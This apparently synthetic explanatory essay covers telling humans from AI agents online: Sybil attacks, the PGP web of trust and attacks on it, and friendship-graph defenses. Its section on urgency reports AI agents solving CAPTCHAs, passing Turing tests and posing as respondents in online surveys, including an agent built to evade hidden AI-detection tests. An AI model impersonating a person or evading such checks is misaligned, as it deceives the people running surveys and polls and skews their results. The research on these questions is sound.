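# Lessons from webs of trust and Sybil defenses for telling humans from AI agents

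## What does it mean to prove that an online account belongs to a person?

An online account is a record that a website or application keeps about a user, including a name, a password, and whatever the user has posted, bought or voted for. The service receives only messages over a network, and it cannot tell from them alone whether the sender is a person, a program, or a person who already has other accounts. Since the early 1990s, cryptographers, programmers and online communities have tried to answer such questions without relying on a central authority. Some had users sign one another's cryptographic keys, some studied who was friends with whom, and some asked members to vouch for newcomers. These methods do not all prove the same thing about an account.

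### Five claims about an account

People who speak of proving that an account is "real" may have any of these claims in mind:

- Naming: this cryptographic key belongs to this named person.
- Humanity: the account holder is a human being.
- Uniqueness: the holder has no other account on this service.
- Presence: a human is at the controls now.
- Authorship: a human wrote this content.

Suppose a town runs an online poll on whether to close its main street to cars. The town needs uniqueness above all, because checking that voters are human wouldn't stop a shopkeeper from voting forty times. It also needs humanity, because a rule against registering twice would still admit a program that registers once. It doesn't need names unless it turns the poll into a formal petition and a clerk has to compare the signatures with the electoral roll. Presence matters when voters can leave their accounts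 to an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions online, because software may then cast the vote from a real resident's only account. If the town also invites comments and wants to know what residents think in their own words, it needs authorship. This is probably the hardest of the five to establish, because a resident at the keyboard can still paste in a paragraph from a chatbot.

Proving one claim does not prove the others. For example, a passport check at registration establishes the holder's name and that the holder was a living person that day, but not who is typing a month later.

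### Keys and signatures

Most systems in this field rely on public-key cryptography. A user's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that the user keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The software computes a third number, the signature, from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and changing a single letter of the message makes the check fail. Nobody has a practical way to compute a valid signature without the private key, so a valid signature proves that somebody who controls that key signed exactly this text. It does not prove who signed, because a thief who copies the key can sign as well as its owner. A laptop can also generate thousands of key pairs in an hour, and nobody can tell from the public keys alone that they came from the same machine.

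### The Sybil attack

*The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by the Microsoft researcher John Douceur, examines what follows when identities are this easy to create. In a Sybil attack, one actor runs many identities that a system counts as separate participants. Each of these is a Sybil identity, whether a person or a program runs it. Brian Zill suggested the name, which alludes to a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities.

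Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer networks, where users' computers store one another's files and do one another's calculations without a company in the middle. Such a network guards against loss by putting each file on several machines. If those are really one machine using several names, all the copies disappear together. He therefore distinguished entities, the machines or people that exist, from identities, the lasting labels by which others know them. A short fingerprint of a public key, known as a hash, makes a good identity in that nobody can forge it and it persists from one exchange to the next. Douceur observed that most earlier research had dealt with these properties but not with whether two identities belong to different entities.

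Douceur's model favors the defenders. Every message reaches everyone within a fixed time, attackers cannot jam the network, and nobody can break the cryptography. The model leaves out direct links between entities, because a physical cable would already identify the entity at the other end. An entity in this model can learn about a stranger from a trusted agency, from its own tests, or from other strangers who vouch for it. Douceur examined the case with no agency, where only the last two sources are available.

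An entity that tests identities itself has to demand a scarce resource, because two strangers can convince it that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. To test bandwidth, it can accept only the replies that arrive within a short interval. To test storage, it can send each identity a large block of incompressible data and later ask for excerpts. To test computing power, it can set a puzzle in which each identity receives a random number y and must find x and z such that the hash of x, y and z strung together ends in n zero bits. Each additional zero bit doubles the work of solving the puzzle, but checking an answer always takes one hash computation.

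Such tests are less reliable when participants have unequal resources. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass it ρ times. If the weakest device is a cheap phone and the attacker rents a server a thousand times as fast, the attacker gets a thousand identities. Testing identities at different times is an even bigger problem, because an attacker can pass as one identity, free the processor, and then pass as another, without limit. Storage is a partial exception, since the tester can keep asking for excerpts of the stored data indefinitely, but honest participants then have to give up most of their disk space to the test.

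The remaining option is to rely on others to vouch for a newcomer. Suppose an entity accepts anyone vouched for by q identities it has already accepted. Douceur called this the tempting solution. It resembles the web of trust in PGP, an encryption program whose users vouch for one another's keys by signing them. But q attackers acting together can vouch for as many Sybil identities as they like. When q is 5, even fewer than five attackers can do this if their combined resources let them pass as five.

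If honest participants run their tests at different times, a lone attacker with the resources for only one identity can still create many. The attacker divides the honest participants into groups of q, the number of people who must vouch for an identity, and presents a different identity to each group in turn. Everyone in the group then vouches for that identity without lying. With 10,000 honest participants and a q of 5, the attacker gets 2,000 identities.

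To keep identities distinct without an authority, a system would have to meet three conditions. All participants must have nearly equal resources, everyone must test everyone else at the same time, and a newcomer must need more vouchers than there are attackers in the whole system. Douceur judged these conditions unattainable in any large network and concluded that such networks need a logically centralized authority.

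A "logically centralized" authority is any single source that settles which identity belongs to which entity, even if it runs on many computers. Passport offices and certificate companies are examples, but a system can also depend on such an authority without its designers paying much attention. One storage network of the time derived each machine's identity partly from its internet address, so it depended on the body that hands out addresses. Douceur warned that a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would remove much of the protection this gave, without any change to the storage network.

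The proofs are short (Douceur called them nearly trivial) and they hold. The last step, from the proofs to the need for an authority, is a judgment about what large networks are like, and it depends on assumptions that later designers have tried to escape:

- Participants begin as strangers, and every voucher counts the same. Real people have acquaintances, and some later defenses use the shape of the friendship graph to limit how many Sybil identities get in.
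- An entity is a bundle of bandwidth, storage and processing power, which attackers can buy. A person also has one body, which cannot be in two places at once.
- The system should admit no counterfeit identities at all. Many services could live with a few, and Douceur granted as much. The price is a smaller margin: if each attacker can hold ten identities, a system that survives one third of its identities being bad survives only one thirtieth of its participants being bad.
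- An authority either exists and has everyone's trust or does not exist. Nothing in the result requires the authority to know what people do after it has checked them, and personhood credentials, which Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, advocate, keep an authority but use cryptography to stop it from following the people it certifies.

The whole argument concerns uniqueness, so it would hold equally in a world without AI, where a human operated every Sybil identity.

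### Why the question has become urgent

Douceur's attackers were limited by hardware, but attackers on services meant for people were limited mostly by human labor, since somebody had to write the fake reviews and answer suspicious moderators. Adler and colleagues argue that this need for labor limited both the scale and the quality of deception. They expect AI to remove this limit as it becomes both harder to tell from people and cheaper to run.

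A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as picking out the traffic lights in a grid of photographs, that a website sets to stop programs. In Douceur's terms it is a resource test, with human attention as the resource. It never showed that each account belonged to a different person, since one person can solve a hundred puzzles and open an account with each. But every account required a few seconds of a person's time, and when software solves the puzzles, it requires only computing power.

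In *Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025), people succeeded 93.3% of the time on 20 types of modern puzzle, and every AI agent fell well short. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) reported much higher scores from a simulated setting with eight agents and ten families of CAPTCHA. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the puzzles, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 70%. The agents did far worse when the page also checked the clicks and drags they used to reach an answer. The best agent then scored 45%, and Opus 4.6 dropped from 88% to about 24% on the same puzzle families.

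CAPTCHAs on live sites may be easier to pass than that stricter test. In *Robot Visions* (2026), freely available vision models got through 92.6% of 500 live sessions of Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely deployed CAPTCHA service. More than a quarter of the million most popular websites use CAPTCHAs.

In September 2026, AI models differed in their ability to solve CAPTCHAs, so a service could hardly rely on these tests to keep AI agents out. Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, described a case from an Anthropic security report in which a CAPTCHA stumped an agent running a Claude model. The model had to find the one shape that did not match the others, and it went over the same images until the challenge expired (Schneier, 2026, *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*). That same month, Lausson (2026), in *« I'm Not a Robot »*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had finished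 all 48 levels of a browser game made of deliberately infuriating CAPTCHAs.

People who doubted an account could once fall back on talking to its holder. The standard experiment is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 such games of up to five minutes with American undergraduates and paid online participants. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character, and 36% of the time when it did not. They chose ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, so they were not merely guessing. In a further 396 games of fifteen minutes each, judges chose GPT-5 59% of the time and ELIZA 17%. Judges who were familiar with chatbots were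 not reliably better at identifying the human.

An earlier experiment had the opposite result. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the machine for the human. But they tested GPT-4, a much older model, and more recent work suggests that the model mattered more than the lack of a time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran 36 untimed games in Finnish, lasting 30 to 100 minutes, in which ChatGPT 5.2 followed instructions it had written itself. They had predicted that Finnish judges would identify the machine. The judges' final verdicts were right 47% of the time and wrong 44%, with the rest undecided. Judges who relied on style did worst, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. A study of 36 games may be too small to detect a modest ability to tell the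 two apart, but an ability that modest would hardly help a moderator.

Humans and machines were easier to tell apart in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken dialogues were correct about 73% of the time. Nine AI models did worse at the same task, averaging 45%.

Online surveys already show the effects of AI agents posing as people. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave a survey containing hidden tests for AI to 211 people in person, and 2.4% failed. On seven commercial survey platforms, between 6% and 41% failed. Some of those failures may have come from people who looked up answers or pasted text, but the flagged responses did change the results. Respondents on the worst platform rated using AI to fill in surveys as more ethical than the in-person group did (2.33 against 0.86), but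 the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the flagged responses.

An expert who knew the tests in advance built an agent that passed every test it attempted. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 payment. That cost keeps such agents out of paid surveys for now, but it would not deter someone who wanted to manipulate a poll's result.

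*From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) points out that people who send agents to online surveys are mostly after a few dollars. Each of them may well be human and hold exactly one account, so a platform that checked humanity and uniqueness perfectly at enrollment would still let them in. The claim that fails is presence, because an agent answers the survey instead of the account holder.

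## How did the PGP web of trust work, and why did so few people use it?

Phil Zimmermann released PGP, short for Pretty Good Privacy, in 1991 so that ordinary people could encrypt and sign their email. Its web of trust deals with naming, or whether a key belongs to a particular person. Suppose Alice wants to write to Joe in private. She can look up his public key on a keyserver, a public directory of keys, but anyone can create a key, label it with Joe's name and email address, and upload it there. If Alice encrypts her message with an impostor's key, the impostor can read it and Joe can't. A central authority could certify which key is Joe's, but PGP instead lets users certify one another's keys.

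### Valid keys and trusted owners

Before signing Blake's key, Alice checks that it is his, usually by comparing its fingerprint with one he gives her in person. Her software then signs the key together with the name and email address attached to it.

GnuPG is a free program that follows OpenPGP, the open standard based on PGP. *Validating other keys on your public keyring*, a section of the GnuPG handbook, distinguishes a key's validity from owner trust. Validity is how sure a user, Alice, can be that a key belongs to the person named on it. Owner trust is how far she relies on that person to check other people's keys before signing them. She may be certain that a key is Blake's and also know that he signs his friends' keys without checking them. The software works out validity, but Alice has to set owner trust herself, choosing between unknown, none, marginal and full for each person. Her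 choices stay private on her own computer.

By default, GnuPG treats a key as valid if it meets two conditions:

- Alice signed it herself, or one person she trusts fully signed it, or three people she trusts marginally signed it.
- The chain of signatures from her key to this one is no more than five steps long.

A signature counts only if the signer's own key is already valid. The handbook's example uses smaller numbers, with two marginally trusted signers and a limit of three steps. Alice has signed Blake's and Dharma's keys, so those are valid no matter how much she trusts their owners. Blake has signed Chloe's key, and Dharma has signed Chloe's and Francis's. Chloe has signed Francis's and Elena's, and Elena has signed Geoff's.

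| Whom Alice trusts | What follows |
|---|---|
| Dharma, fully | Chloe's and Francis's keys are valid. |
| Blake and Dharma, marginally | Chloe's key is valid because both signed it. Francis's has only Dharma's signature and falls short. |
| Chloe and Dharma, marginally | Chloe's key falls short, so her signature on Francis's key doesn't count, and his falls short too. |
| Blake, Chloe and Dharma, marginally | Chloe's key is valid, so her signature and Dharma's make Francis's valid. Elena's has only Chloe's signature and falls short. |
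| Blake, Chloe and Elena, fully | Chloe's, Francis's and Elena's keys are valid. Geoff's is four steps away, so it is not. |

Owner trust also blocks the vouching attack that Douceur described. *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, 2011) points out that a thousand signatures from invented people have no effect on Alice's computer unless she manually sets a trust level for those people, which she has no reason to do. But the web of trust was never meant to ensure that each person has only one key. Many users have several, such as one for work and one for private mail, and all of them can be valid.

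### Why a chain of signatures is not enough

Even within the five-step limit, PGP will follow a chain of signatures from Alice to Joe only if she has told it that she trusts everyone in between, as Hal Finney explained in *PGP Web of Trust Misconceptions*. Suppose Alice has signed Ben's key, Ben has signed Carla's, Carla has signed Dev's, and Dev has signed Joe's. If Alice doesn't know Dev, either personally or by reputation, she can't tell whether he checked Joe's key or signed it as a favor. In practice, then, she can write securely only to people she knows and to people they know.

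Finney's remedy was a second kind of signature that would vouch for a person's care in signing as well as their name. People would give it only to those they knew well, whereas they often gave an ordinary signature after just glancing at a stranger's driver's license. Without something like this second signature, Finney expected users to collect long lists of signatures in the hope that a future correspondent would know one of the signers. Finney also expected central certifiers to appear. One was starting up at the time, and it would sign a key for anyone who sent it a signed check bearing their name.

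### What happens at a keysigning party

Keysigning parties let people collect those signatures in bulk. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a widely used version of Linux, holds one at its annual conference, DebConf. In 2003, DebConf used a method devised by Len Sassaman. Participants sent in their public keys before a deadline, and the organizers published a list of all the fingerprints. At home, participants checked their own entries and computed a hash of the whole list. If the hashes matched at the party, everyone had the same list. Since each owner had already checked their own entry, nobody had to read a fingerprint aloud to every other guest.

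They still have to check one another's identity. Under the rules in Debian's *Keysigning*, a key's owner must prove their identity in person, usually with a government photo ID. Otherwise, anyone with a stolen ID could claim to be acting for its owner. After the party, each signer fetches the other participants' keys, compares the fingerprints with the list, signs the keys and emails them back.

If all 50 people at a key-signing party sign each other's keys, they produce 50 × 49 = 2,450 signatures. If two people need a minute to check each other's passports, and 25 pairs do so at a time, the checks take 49 minutes. Each person then has 49 keys to process at home. At two minutes a key, that takes 98 minutes per person, or about 82 hours for the group. Doubling the party to 100 people would roughly quadruple the number of signatures, to 9,900.

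DebConf now spreads key signing over the whole conference. In July 2025, Wolf and McDowell (2025) scheduled a twenty-minute session, *Continuous Key-Signing Party introduction*, to explain the procedure and check the hash of the shared list. Attendees could then sign keys whenever they met. In *Get your personalized map of DebConf25 in Brest*, Wolf (2025) also offered each attendee a diagram of their position in the web of trust to help them decide whom to approach.

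A key-signing party does little for owner trust, because checking someone's passport doesn't show how carefully that person checks other people's. *Trust transitivity in social networks* (2010) describes a tendency for people to sign keys from outside their own circle just to add connections to the web. Such a signature helps the signer's friends write to the stranger, but it gives the signer no reason to accept keys the stranger has signed.

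### What the web looked like in 2009

Ulrich and colleagues downloaded the keyservers' full database from December 2009, which held 2,725,504 keys. Only 325,410 of these, or 12%, were still valid and had given or received at least one signature. The largest set in which a chain of signatures led from every key to every other contained 44,952 keys, less than 2% of the total.

A member of that set could follow chains to the rest of the set and to about 92,000 keys outside it. Together, these made up 5% of the keys on the servers. That figure probably understates how well active users were connected, because the servers never deleted anything and many of the other keys must have been experiments or long forgotten. But people outside the set could verify very little. Fourteen years earlier, a user named Will (1995) had complained of the same thing in *Re: the problem that destroyed PGP*, after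 looking through the keys on MIT's server and finding disconnected "islands" of signatures, with most keys unsigned or signed only by their owners.

Even inside the set, chains were long. The average distance between two keys was 6.07 steps, more than the five GnuPG allows by default. Within five steps, three quarters of the members could reach no more than about 30,500 keys, and within three steps no more than about 3,300. By Ulrich and colleagues' own figures, only the best-placed key could reach about 40,000 of the 45,000 keys within five steps, though their conclusion applies that number to the set in general. These counts of reachable keys are all upper bounds, because owner trust is private and the researchers could only count the chains that would work if users trusted every signer along the way. Most members also had signatures from just one or two people, so their keys couldn't be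 validated through three marginally trusted signers.

The connected set at least held together when major signers were removed. Removing the 240 best-connected keys left 40,000 connected, and removing three organizations that certified keys in bulk left 42,455. One of these organizations, the German publisher Heise, had signed 23,813 keys, but only 2,578 of them belonged to the connected set. About nine in ten of the people who got Heise's signature therefore never signed a key that led back to the set. They seem to have wanted a certificate from an organization they had heard of, much as Finney expected, and had little interest in vouching for anybody else.

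### Why most people stayed out

One common explanation is that PGP was too hard to use. For *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015) asked pairs of people in a laboratory to email each other using Mailvelope, a PGP tool that works inside ordinary webmail. They concluded that PGP was "still unusable for the masses", more than fifteen years after the well-known study their title alludes to. But how hard PGP is to use depends a lot on the program. In tests reported in *Secure Email* (2021), participants struggled most with the mail program Thunderbird, where the necessary settings were deep in the menus. FlowCrypt, which creates a key in a few clicks and searches the keyservers for the recipient's, removed nearly all the difficulties.

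FlowCrypt made encryption easier, but a key that software finds by searching for an email address could still belong to an impostor. The 2009 data suggest that difficult software was only part of the problem. The owners of those 2.7 million keys had all managed to create a key, and somebody had uploaded it, yet 88% of the keys were not part of the web.

A better explanation is that newcomers had to do the work before they got any benefit. They first had to find people to sign their key. *Putting Taiwan on the kernel.org Keysigning Map* (Tsai, 2018) describes how hard that was in Taiwan, even for someone who worked on the Linux kernel. The signatures then helped only with correspondents who already knew one of the signers.

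## Which attacks damaged keysigning and the keyservers?

A signature on a key helps only people who can find it, so many people published their signatures on the keyservers. In June 2019, unknown attackers used those servers to attach about 150,000 junk signatures to the key of Robert J. Hansen, who maintains GnuPG's list of frequently asked questions. They attached about 55,000 more to the key of Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a Debian developer. Developers call this certificate flooding. GnuPG could stop working for people who downloaded a flooded key, though the attack didn't make any false key valid.

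### Why strangers could flood a key

Nobody needs the owner's permission to sign a key. Anyone can download Blake's public key, sign it and upload the result. The old keyservers added the new signature to those already there. Guests at keysigning parties email the signed key back to its owner as a courtesy, but nothing requires them to. The OpenPGP standard sets no limit on how many signatures a key can carry.

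The servers couldn't delete the junk because they were designed only to add information. Hansen, in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*, traces this design to discussions in the early 1990s, when PGP's early users worried that a repressive government would force a keyserver operator to replace somebody's key with one it chose. Servers around the world regularly compared their directories, so if a government made one operator delete a key, the next comparison would restore it. Even revoking a signature only adds a second one that cancels the first.

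A network that restores whatever a censor removes will also restore junk. These users had assumed that the dangers were tampering and deletion, and that additions were harmless. Hansen needed to delete 150,000 signatures from his key, but the designers had ruled out deletion. If a single operator had deleted them anyway, their server would have received them again at its next comparison with another server.

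Nobody could order all the operators to act together. They were independent by design, so that governments would have no central target. Their software, SKS, had begun as a proof of concept for a doctoral thesis, and Hansen writes that nobody in the keyserver community felt qualified to overhaul it. The danger was well known. Gillmor recounts in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* that more than a year earlier, someone had put about 5,000 junk signatures on the key of Werner Koch, GnuPG's main developer.

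### How 150,000 signatures stopped GnuPG

The keyservers could handle a key with about 150,000 signatures, but GnuPG could not. According to *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations*, GnuPG stored a key's parts as a simple list, and the time for some lookups grew with the square of the list's length. A key normally has no more than about a thousand signatures. With 150 times as many, these lookups take 22,500 times as long, so one that took a tenth of a second would take more than half an hour.

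Gillmor found that checking his signature on a version of a program took 145 seconds of processor time after his key was flooded, when it would normally take less than one. Other people's keys could cause the same trouble if Hansen or Gillmor had signed them, because GnuPG had to load the signer's flooded key to check the signature.

Flooding could also have blocked security updates, since many Linux systems use GnuPG to check that an update is genuine. The risk depended on where a system got its keys. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, explained in *CVE-2019-13050* that its customers were safe because it ships its keys with the system and stores them separately from the user's own. People who relied on keyservers could protect themselves by no longer downloading from them, but then they wouldn't learn when a correspondent revoked a stolen key. On GnuPG's mailing list, Hansen worried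 most about aid workers and reporters in war zones, who knew only that they should refresh their keys now and then. He expected them to see GnuPG break and stop using it.

### What replaced the old servers

GnuPG's developers responded with version 2.2.17, which by default ignores other people's signatures on any key that comes from a keyserver. This defeated the flooding, but it discarded the genuine signatures along with the junk. Arch Linux needed those signatures to authenticate its packages. Schwartz (2019), in *2.2.17 release is broken by design and breaks pacman*, reported that the new version broke Arch's package installer, and Arch reversed the change.

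A different kind of keyserver had opened about two weeks before the attack became known. In the announcement of its software, Sequoia-PGP's *Hagrid* (2019), the developers complained that people wrongly treated the old servers as a telephone book with verified entries. The new server lists a key under an email address only after the address's owner answers a confirmation message. Each address can have just one key, and its owner can remove the listing at any time. At first the server published no third-party signatures. It now publishes those that the key's owner has approved, so a stranger can no longer add anything to Blake's entry.

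Confirming an address proves less than a passport check does, since someone who has broken into Joe's mailbox can confirm a key for it. It also gives a good deal of power to the new server's single operator, whereas the old network had many operators and no checks. The new server fits Douceur's description of a logically centralized authority, although it certifies control of a mailbox.

The pool, a shared internet address that led to one or another of the old independent servers, closed in June 2021. One volunteer had long run it alone, according to the mailing-list discussion *recommendation for key servers*. The immediate cause of the closure was European data protection law. People were asking for their data to be deleted, and the pool had no formal structure that could make server operators comply (Gallagher 2021, *gpg: keyserver receive failed*). Some of the servers still synchronize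 with one another, mostly using newer software. According to pgpkeys.eu's *The State of the Keyservers in 2024*, all modern keyservers honored deletion requests by January 2024, which ended the no-deletion rule that had protected keys from censors.

### Lookalike keys

An older problem with the open directory was that attackers could imitate someone else's key. A PGP fingerprint is 40 hexadecimal digits long, which is hard to read aloud or remember, so people often used only the last eight, known as the short key ID. There are about 4.3 billion possible short IDs, so two keys rarely share one by accident, but an attacker can keep generating keys until one ends in the same eight digits as the target's.

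Klafter and Swanson (2014), in *Evil 32*, needed four seconds on a graphics card to make a key with the same short ID as an existing one. They then made a lookalike for every key in the web of trust's largest connected set. At that rate, the 45,000 keys in the set in 2009 would take about two days. When a user requested a key by its short ID, GnuPG imported every matching key without warning.

The project was meant as a demonstration, but somebody downloaded the lookalikes and uploaded them all to the keyservers. In June 2016, *Stop it with those short PGP key IDs!* (Wolf, 2016) described what looked like the first malicious case. A Debian contributor named Gustavo had a second key in his name that he knew nothing about. It bore signatures from lookalikes of the three keys that had signed his real one. A website that searched for chains of signatures between keys identified keys by short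 ID, and it found three chains from Wolf's key to the impostor's. That August, The Register (2016) reported fake keys for Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, and for a developer of the anonymity network Tor. These may well have come from the same upload.

The remedy was to compare whole fingerprints, or better still to have software compare them. Using 16 digits instead of eight makes a particular person's ID much harder to copy, but it doesn't make IDs unique. Wellons (2019), in *The Long Key ID Collider*, produced two keys with the same 16-digit ID in about four hours on one computer. This was possible because he could use any two keys that matched. With 2^64 possible IDs, a match becomes likely after roughly 2^32 keys, or about 4 billion, and Wellons was lucky to find one after a billion. Copying a chosen person's ID takes around 2^64 attempts. At Klafter and Swanson's speed, one graphics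 card would need some 540 years, and 540 cards would need a year.

A dishonest developer could still exploit a pair of keys with the same ID. *Practical Collision Attack Against Long Key IDs in PGP* (Soatok, 2026) describes a scenario in which the developer persuades colleagues to sign the first key and later uses the second to distribute malicious software. If anyone objects, the developer can blame an outsider for copying the ID. *Collision attack against long Key Ids* (Gallagher, 2026) replied that this is a weakness only if people treat IDs as unique, which current guides no longer recommend. That is true, but people kept treating the shorter IDs as unique for years after they knew this was unsafe.

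### Moving a signature from one key to another

*SHA-1 is a Shambles* (Leurent and Peyrin, 2020) describes a more serious attack than lookalike keys or flooding, because it could succeed even when the signer did everything correctly. Comparing full fingerprints exposes a lookalike key, and flooding a key doesn't change whose key it is.

PGP signs a hash of a key and the identity attached to it, so the signature is also valid for any other data with the same hash. A good hash function makes such a match practically impossible to find. Older versions of GnuPG used the hash function SHA-1, which cryptographers had known since 2004 to be weak in theory.

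Suppose Mallory wants a key that others will accept as Alice's. Mallory creates two keys, one with Alice's name and one with Mallory's own name and photograph. Both contain filler data, which in the second key is in the picture file after the end of the image. Mallory chooses the filler so that the data a signer would sign for the photograph has the same hash as the data for Alice's name. At a keysigning party, Mallory shows a genuine passport, and a careful guest signs the key and photograph. Mallory then copies the photograph's signature onto the key with Alice's name, where it is also valid.

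Leurent and Peyrin rented 900 graphics cards for two months, at a cost of $75,000, to find the filler. They estimated that someone else could do it for $45,000, and the same filler would work against many victims. The attack leaves traces, and Brinkmann (2020), in *"SHA-1 is a Shambles" and forging PGP WoT signatures*, noted that a signer could find the victim's name hidden in the picture file. He advised people not to sign photographs at all.

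About 1% of the key signatures made in 2019 used SHA-1. Leurent and Peyrin warned GnuPG's developers before publishing, and version 2.2.18 rejects SHA-1 key signatures dated after 19 January 2019 (Koch 2019, *GnuPG 2.2.18 released*). The researchers also dated their example keys far in the future so that nobody could misuse them. Debian never applied the fix to the old GnuPG 1, and its security tracker still lists that version as vulnerable (*CVE-2019-14855*). But forged signatures had already become less useful, because after the flooding GnuPG no longer accepted other people's signatures from keyservers by default.

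### The card from the Transnational Republic

Martin Krafft, a Debian developer, tested the web of trust during a keysigning party at Debian's conference in Oaxtepec, Mexico, on 19 May 2006. He started showing people an identity card from the Transnational Republic, which is not a country. The card had his photograph and real name on it. Krafft (2006) wrote on Debian's mailing list that he had shown it to the owners of up to 120 keys and that only about 10% had noticed and asked about it. He had tried the same thing at two earlier events, with similar results.

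Large parties relied on somebody raising the alarm if a document looked suspicious. Wolf (2014) recalls in *What defines an identity?* that more than 200 people at the previous year's conference in Finland stood in a ring and swapped passports, sometimes in bad light. After two hours, he writes, "nobody was checking anything anymore." Noticing a bad document wasn't enough either, because Krafft carried an official card to show anyone who objected. The objection usually ended there, and the next person in the ring knew nothing about it.

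The 10% figure is open to dispute. One developer, Javier Fernández-Sanguino Peña, said that at the party he had noted which keys he would not sign, without telling their owners, so some people may have silently rejected Krafft's card. Krafft replied that counting the signatures he eventually received wouldn't settle the matter, because many guests never get around to signing anything. Others, including Wolf, had known him for years and didn't need a card. The name on the card was also real, so no false identity entered the web. The test does show that many people accepted a document without asking who had issued it, and a card with an invented name might have worked as well.

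Debian's developers disagreed about who was at fault. Manoj Srivastava accused Krafft of bad faith, while Steve Langasek thought the criticism should go to the nine in ten who had raised no objection. Krafft blamed the two-hour marathon. He thought a signature should mean that the signer is familiar with the person, which a passport can't establish.

Debian held traditional keysigning parties for a couple more years and then stopped expecting everyone to sign everyone else's key. In *Back home, keys signed and all* (2009), Wolf was glad to be rid of the long queues and the "pointless document checking". Debian now lets each signer decide what evidence is convincing.

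### Trust that an attacker has earned

An attacker can also earn familiarity. In March 2024, the Microsoft engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan had begun contributing useful work in 2021 and gradually gained the authority to publish new releases. Other accounts, which may have been Sybil identities, had pressed the overworked maintainer to share control. Tan then published two releases with hidden code that would have let the attacker into many computers through their remote-login software. Freund found the backdoor only because logins had become about half a second slower.

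Tan's signatures on the releases were valid and correctly showed that Tan had made them, so this was not an attack on PGP. A passport check might have exposed an invented name, but neither that check nor two years of good work could have revealed to colleagues what the contributor intended to do.

Breaking the cryptography was the most expensive of these attacks, and GnuPG's developers dealt with it in a single release. Flooding broke the directory, and lookalike keys left people unable to reliably find the right entry in it, though neither attack broke the cryptography. Repairing that damage took years, because developers had to build new servers and users had to give up old habits. Krafft and Tan dealt directly with the people who vouch, so the software had nothing to detect. Eric Swanson, the co-author of *Evil 32*, called GnuPG's cryptography "100 percent rock solid" in Threatpost's *Of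 GPG Collisions and UX Security*, and said that an attacker is almost always better off going after the user.

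## How can a friendship graph reveal fake identities?

Krafft's test showed that some people will vouch for almost anyone. Defenses based on friendship graphs are designed to allow for this and to limit how many Sybil identities each mistake lets in. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) starts from the observation that identities are easier to create than trust. An attacker such as Mallory can create a million accounts, but has to win over a real person for every link to the honest part of the network. All of Mallory's accounts therefore connect to the honest part through those few links. The aim is to get close to one identity per person without anyone having to prove their name.

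### Many identities behind a few friendships

In these systems, each identity is a point in a graph and each friendship is an edge, a line joining two points. The honest users and their friendships with one another form the honest region. Mallory's identities form the Sybil region, and Mallory can link them to one another at will. The edges between the two regions are called attack edges.

A friendship counts only if two people have exchanged a secret key outside the system, for instance by phone. If Mallory persuades Alice to exchange one, Mallory can share it with 10,000 Sybil identities, but Alice's software treats every message that uses the key as coming from the same friend, so Mallory still has only one attack edge. To get more, Mallory has to befriend someone else or break into the account of someone who already has friends. SybilGuard's users limit themselves to about 30 friends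 each, so a stolen account gives Mallory at most about 30 attack edges.

If 10,000 Sybil identities hang on 100 attack edges, removing just 100 links would cut off all 10,000. A group of 10,000 real people would normally have many more links to the outside. Conductance measures this kind of isolation. For a group S, it is

φ(S) = |cut(S)| / vol(S)

where |cut(S)| is the number of links between the group and everyone else, and vol(S) is the total you get by adding up how many links each member has. If the 10,000 Sybil identities have ten links each, their conductance is 100 / 100,000 = 0.001. Creating another 10,000 without gaining any attack edges halves it. The conductance of a whole graph G is that of its most isolated group:

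φ(G) = the smallest φ(S) among groups with vol(S) ≤ |E|

where |E| is the number of links in the graph. The condition keeps the group to half of the network or less.

Conductance is harder to fake than other features of a friendship graph. *SoK*, by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, describes an attacker who copies the honest network exactly and then joins the two with attack edges. Even before they are joined, the copy has the same mix of popular and unpopular members as the original. Joining them also barely changes clustering, which is how often two friends of the same person are friends with each other. On a Facebook network of 63,392 people, adding 8,119 attack edges left clustering at 0.25 but reduced the estimated conductance from 0.020 to 0.005. With ten times as many attack edges, conductance was back at 0.020 and no longer revealed the attack.

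### Random walks and mixing time

Searching directly for the most isolated group is impractical because it requires a map of the whole network, and no known method finds the answer quickly in large graphs. SybilGuard and its successors instead use random walks, which start at one person and repeatedly move to a randomly chosen friend. After enough steps, the walk is about equally likely to have just crossed any friendship in the network, wherever it started.

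The mixing time is the number of steps this takes. Let m be the number of friendships. A walk can cross each of them in two directions, so there are 2m possible last steps. If P(v, k, e) is the probability that step k of a walk from person v is the crossing e, the mixing time is

t = the smallest k for which ½ Σₑ |P(v, k, e) − 1/(2m)| ≤ Δ for every v

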